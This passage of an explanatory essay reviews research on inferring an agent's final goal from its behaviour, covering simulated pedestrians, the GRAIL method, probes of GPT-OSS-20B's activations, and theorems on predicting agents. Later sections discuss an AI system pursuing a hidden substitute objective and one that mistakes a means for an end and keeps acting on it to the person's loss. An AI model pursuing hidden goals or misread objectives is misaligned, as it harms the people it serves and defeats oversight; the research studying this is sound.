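In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places, such as somewhere to eat or attend a class. Each pedestrian has lasting preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. On each walk, the pedestrian chooses a place and takes nearly the shortest route to it. The researchers trained neural networks on 2,040 walks by 15 pedestrians and tested them on 480 new walks by the same pedestrians.

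One network received only the beginning of the current walk. The best network also received 15 other walks by the same pedestrian and used them to estimate the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs before predicting the destination.

| Share of the route seen | Correct from the current route alone | Correct with the pedestrian's other walks as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| 30% | 16.5% | 24.1% |
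| 50% | 28.0% | 36.3% |
| 70% | 36.4% | 45.5% |
| 90% | 51.5% | 58.5% |

A blind guess would be right about 4 per cent of the time. Always naming the place the pedestrian had visited most often would be right 12.3 per cent of the time, without looking at the current route. After a tenth of the route, the best network was only slightly better than this rule, and nearly all its success at that stage came from knowing the pedestrian's history. An observer of a country that runs its forty-year plan once has no such history and would have only the kind of evidence in the middle column.

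Better software would help only a limited amount, because many destinations still fit the path halfway along the route. Doering and colleagues also tested a Bayesian observer whose assumptions about how pedestrians choose routes were close to the truth. It was right 35 per cent of the time at the halfway point, slightly less often than the best network, and 68 per cent of the time after nine tenths of the route.

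The best network had more trouble inferring pedestrians' beliefs than their destinations. When a pedestrian stops visiting a favourite café, the reason may be a new preference or a mistaken belief that the café has closed. The network had an F1 score of 0.33 in identifying places that a pedestrian wrongly believed were closed. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive answers that are right with the share of true cases found.) Its training had included the pedestrians' actual beliefs, which nobody could supply for real people. Cuoco and Zapatero found a similar problem with investors, since either an investor's beliefs or an unusual final aim can explain the same portfolio.

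The pedestrians share no accumulation phase and no common road to all 24 places, so evidence about the destination arrives throughout the walk. Over the first nine tenths of the route, each additional tenth raised the score of the network given only the current route by 2 to 9 percentage points. The driver who wants to stay in the middle of the road reveals almost all the evidence in the last few units of time, so a curve like the one in the table would greatly overstate how well an observer could infer the goal of an agent near a turnpike.

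*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) studies how an observer can infer the goals of agents that don't take the best route. Many methods assume that an agent acts almost optimally and treat any departure as noise. GRAIL instead collects examples of the agent pursuing each candidate goal and trains a separate program to imitate each set. It then checks which program best matches the first part of a new route.

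In one test, agents start at the western edge of a grid and head for either the north-east or the south-east corner. They always take a shortest route, but out of habit they go north first to reach the north-east corner and east first to reach the south-east corner. An optimal agent without this habit could go five squares east before committing to either corner. After seeing 20 to 40 per cent of each route, GRAIL identified every goal correctly. A method that had learned optimal behaviour scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on F1, which is no better than chance with two goals. That method seems to have been unusually weak. No shortest route to the south-east corner starts by going north, so any observer who assumed shortest routes should have recognised at least the agents heading for the north-east corner.

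In another test, the agents turned pointlessly on the spot before every action. The table compares the F1 scores of the method that had learned optimal behaviour with those of the best version of GRAIL in each case.

| Candidate goals | Approximate score from blind guessing | Optimal-behaviour method, 10% seen | GRAIL, 10% seen | Optimal-behaviour method, 30% seen | GRAIL, 30% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
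| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

These are averages of ten runs, which often varied widely, and each goal had only three test routes. GRAIL's advantage is clearest with six goals. Elhadad and colleagues also tested GRAIL on a simulated robot arm that reached for one of four targets with random noise in its movements. The observer saw only the first 2 per cent of each movement, and GRAIL's F1 score was up to about 0.4 higher than that of a method that had learned the best movements.

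None of these agents accumulates anything, and the arm can start moving towards its target at once. The study adds to the earlier argument about careless agents. Random carelessness hides a final goal, but a regular habit can reveal it earlier than optimal behaviour would, if the agent has different habits for different goals. The observer can use such a habit only after seeing the agent, or others like it, pursue each goal.

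### Looking inside a language model

A final goal may affect an agent's valuations before it changes the agent's actions. Researchers can try to find a goal inside a language model because they can record its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. They gave it a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a marked square, one move at a time. About 97 per cent of its moves were optimal on 7-by-7 grids, and about 79 per cent were on 15-by-15 grids.

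Some of the maps also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who inferred goals from the resources an agent gathers would wrongly conclude that a model that picked up a useless key planned to open a door.

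To look for the goal inside the model, Arghal and colleagues trained a separate small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. They used activations from just before the model began to reason about its move. The probe correctly labelled between 83 and 99 per cent of goal squares, depending on the size of the grid, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as goals too. When restricted to a single square, its prediction was on average less than two squares from the real goal, even on the largest grids.

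The activations therefore revealed the goal's approximate position before the model had made a move. But the goal was marked on the map in the prompt, so anyone who read the prompt already knew it. The experiment shows that the activations still contain information about a stated goal, but it doesn't test whether a probe could find a goal that the model was hiding or that nobody had written down.

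Another probe was trained to predict the model's next ten moves. Using activations recorded before the model reasoned, it got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among the four directions. Using activations recorded after reasoning, it got the first move right 66.5 per cent of the time. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. Longer plans and the map were both easier to decode from the earlier activations than from the later ones. An observer looking for a distant goal might therefore learn more from the earlier activations, at least in this model.

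A probe can find information that the model does not use. Arghal and colleagues tested for this by replacing some of the model's activations with ones from a map on which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The model changed its moves only when they replaced activations in all layers at once. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had found the map, had no effect. It is therefore still unclear whether the information the probes read guides the model's actions.

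The model never spent a long time accumulating resources, and its goal was the same in every run on a given map. The closest it came to acquiring a resource was fetching a key to open a door. A direct test would need models with different hidden aims that first had to gather the same resources, and a probe that tried to tell the models apart while they did so.

### Behaviour in a new situation

An observer who wants to know how an agent will behave at the end of a plan has to predict its choices in circumstances the agent has not yet met. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows when this is possible, under assumptions that favour the observer. The paper assumes that the agent always chooses whatever it expects to give the best result, and that it knows the true effects of its actions in the situation where the observer has been watching.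 It also assumes that the observer has unlimited records of those actions and their results, and knows how much the agent values each result.

In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. A patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome. Suppose that everyone now starts taking a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to a level that 40 per cent of patients already had. Among those patients, B always worked and A worked half the time. This appears to favour B, but the records contain nothing about how the other 60 per cent would respond to either treatment if a drug changed their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of beliefs that fit the records equally well:

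| | Expected success for everyone, first set of beliefs | Expected success for everyone, second set of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B | 80% | 40% |

An AI system with the first set of beliefs would choose B, and one with the second set would choose A. The observer cannot tell which set the system holds, because both would have led to the same behaviour so far.

Their first theorem gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out an action. When an outcome is either good or bad and the observer has no further information about the patient, the observer can rule out A if

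P(new level and good outcome, under B) + P(new level and bad outcome, under A) > 1

Patients at the "new level" here are those who already had the blood pressure that the drug will produce. The records show what happens to these patients. For all the others, the observer must allow that the system may expect B to fail and A to succeed. In the example the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the observer cannot rule out A. If nearly all patients had already been at the new level, the sum could have exceeded 1. Prediction is therefore easiest when the new situation resembles one that was already common.

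If the agent learns that something will change but not how, the observer cannot rule out any action, however good the records are. If the agent also knows the true effects of its actions in several experimental settings, records from those settings can narrow the range of beliefs it might hold. In work by Cao and colleagues, a second environment helped the observer in a similar way.

Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that pursues a hidden substitute for the result the observer records. The medical system might, for example, have its own standard of health. If the observer knows nothing about how this standard relates to recorded health, the records cannot be used to narrow down the system's preference between the treatments. If the observer instead knows that at least 90 per cent of patients with good recorded outcomes are also healthy by the system's standard, the records still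 provide some information. In the original example, the observer could conclude that the system expected B's success rate to be at most 40 percentage points below A's. With the hidden standard, this limit rises to 64 points.

This analysis involves a single decision and no accumulation phase. Its difficulty comes from unknown beliefs, whereas an observer of the two planners knows the technology and lacks only the goal. However, the planners' observer has no earlier results to record, because the terminal payoff arrives only on the last day. The hidden substitute is therefore the closer comparison. Both cases suggest that an observer needs some independent knowledge of how an agent's final goal relates to its earlier actions.

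### Mistaking a means for an end

An observer who watched the shipbuilder for thirty years might reasonably conclude that steel mills were its final goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines what happens when an AI system makes this kind of mistake about a person and acts on it.

The example has three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. If it tries to leave, it has a small chance at each step of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step. It can stay there indefinitely or move on to the goal, where it receives a large reward once and is sent back to the common state.

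Suppose the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100 per step and the goal gives a reward of 100. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. Suppose an AI system has learned these values from a person but assigns the intermediate state a reward of 5 instead of a penalty of 1. By its learned values, it earns 5 per step if it stays there and about 1.03 if it keeps going to the goal, so it stays. The person then loses 1 per step, which is the worst possible outcome.

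A common method of teaching AI systems what people want can produce this error. People compare pairs of short sequences of events, and the system infers rewards that would explain their choices. The method assumes that people judge each sequence only by what happens in it. But people also consider where a sequence leads, so they prefer one that ends in the intermediate state to one that ends in the common state. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way between single steps, the system will mistake each state's whole future value for an immediate reward. More data of the same kind would not help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data.

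The example has only one final goal, so it doesn't test whether an observer could tell two goals apart, and its agent accumulates nothing. But the intermediate state resembles a turnpike in that it is easy to stay there and it is valuable mainly because of what comes later. An AI system that learned the shipbuilder's wishes from choices made in the middle of the plan could make the same mistake and keep building steel mills when it was time to build ships.

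Marklund and colleagues suggest that future systems may learn to separate means from ends, but doubt that they will do so perfectly. In the example where the goal has a reward of 100, the system stays in the intermediate state forever if it mistakenly assigns that state a reward of only 1.
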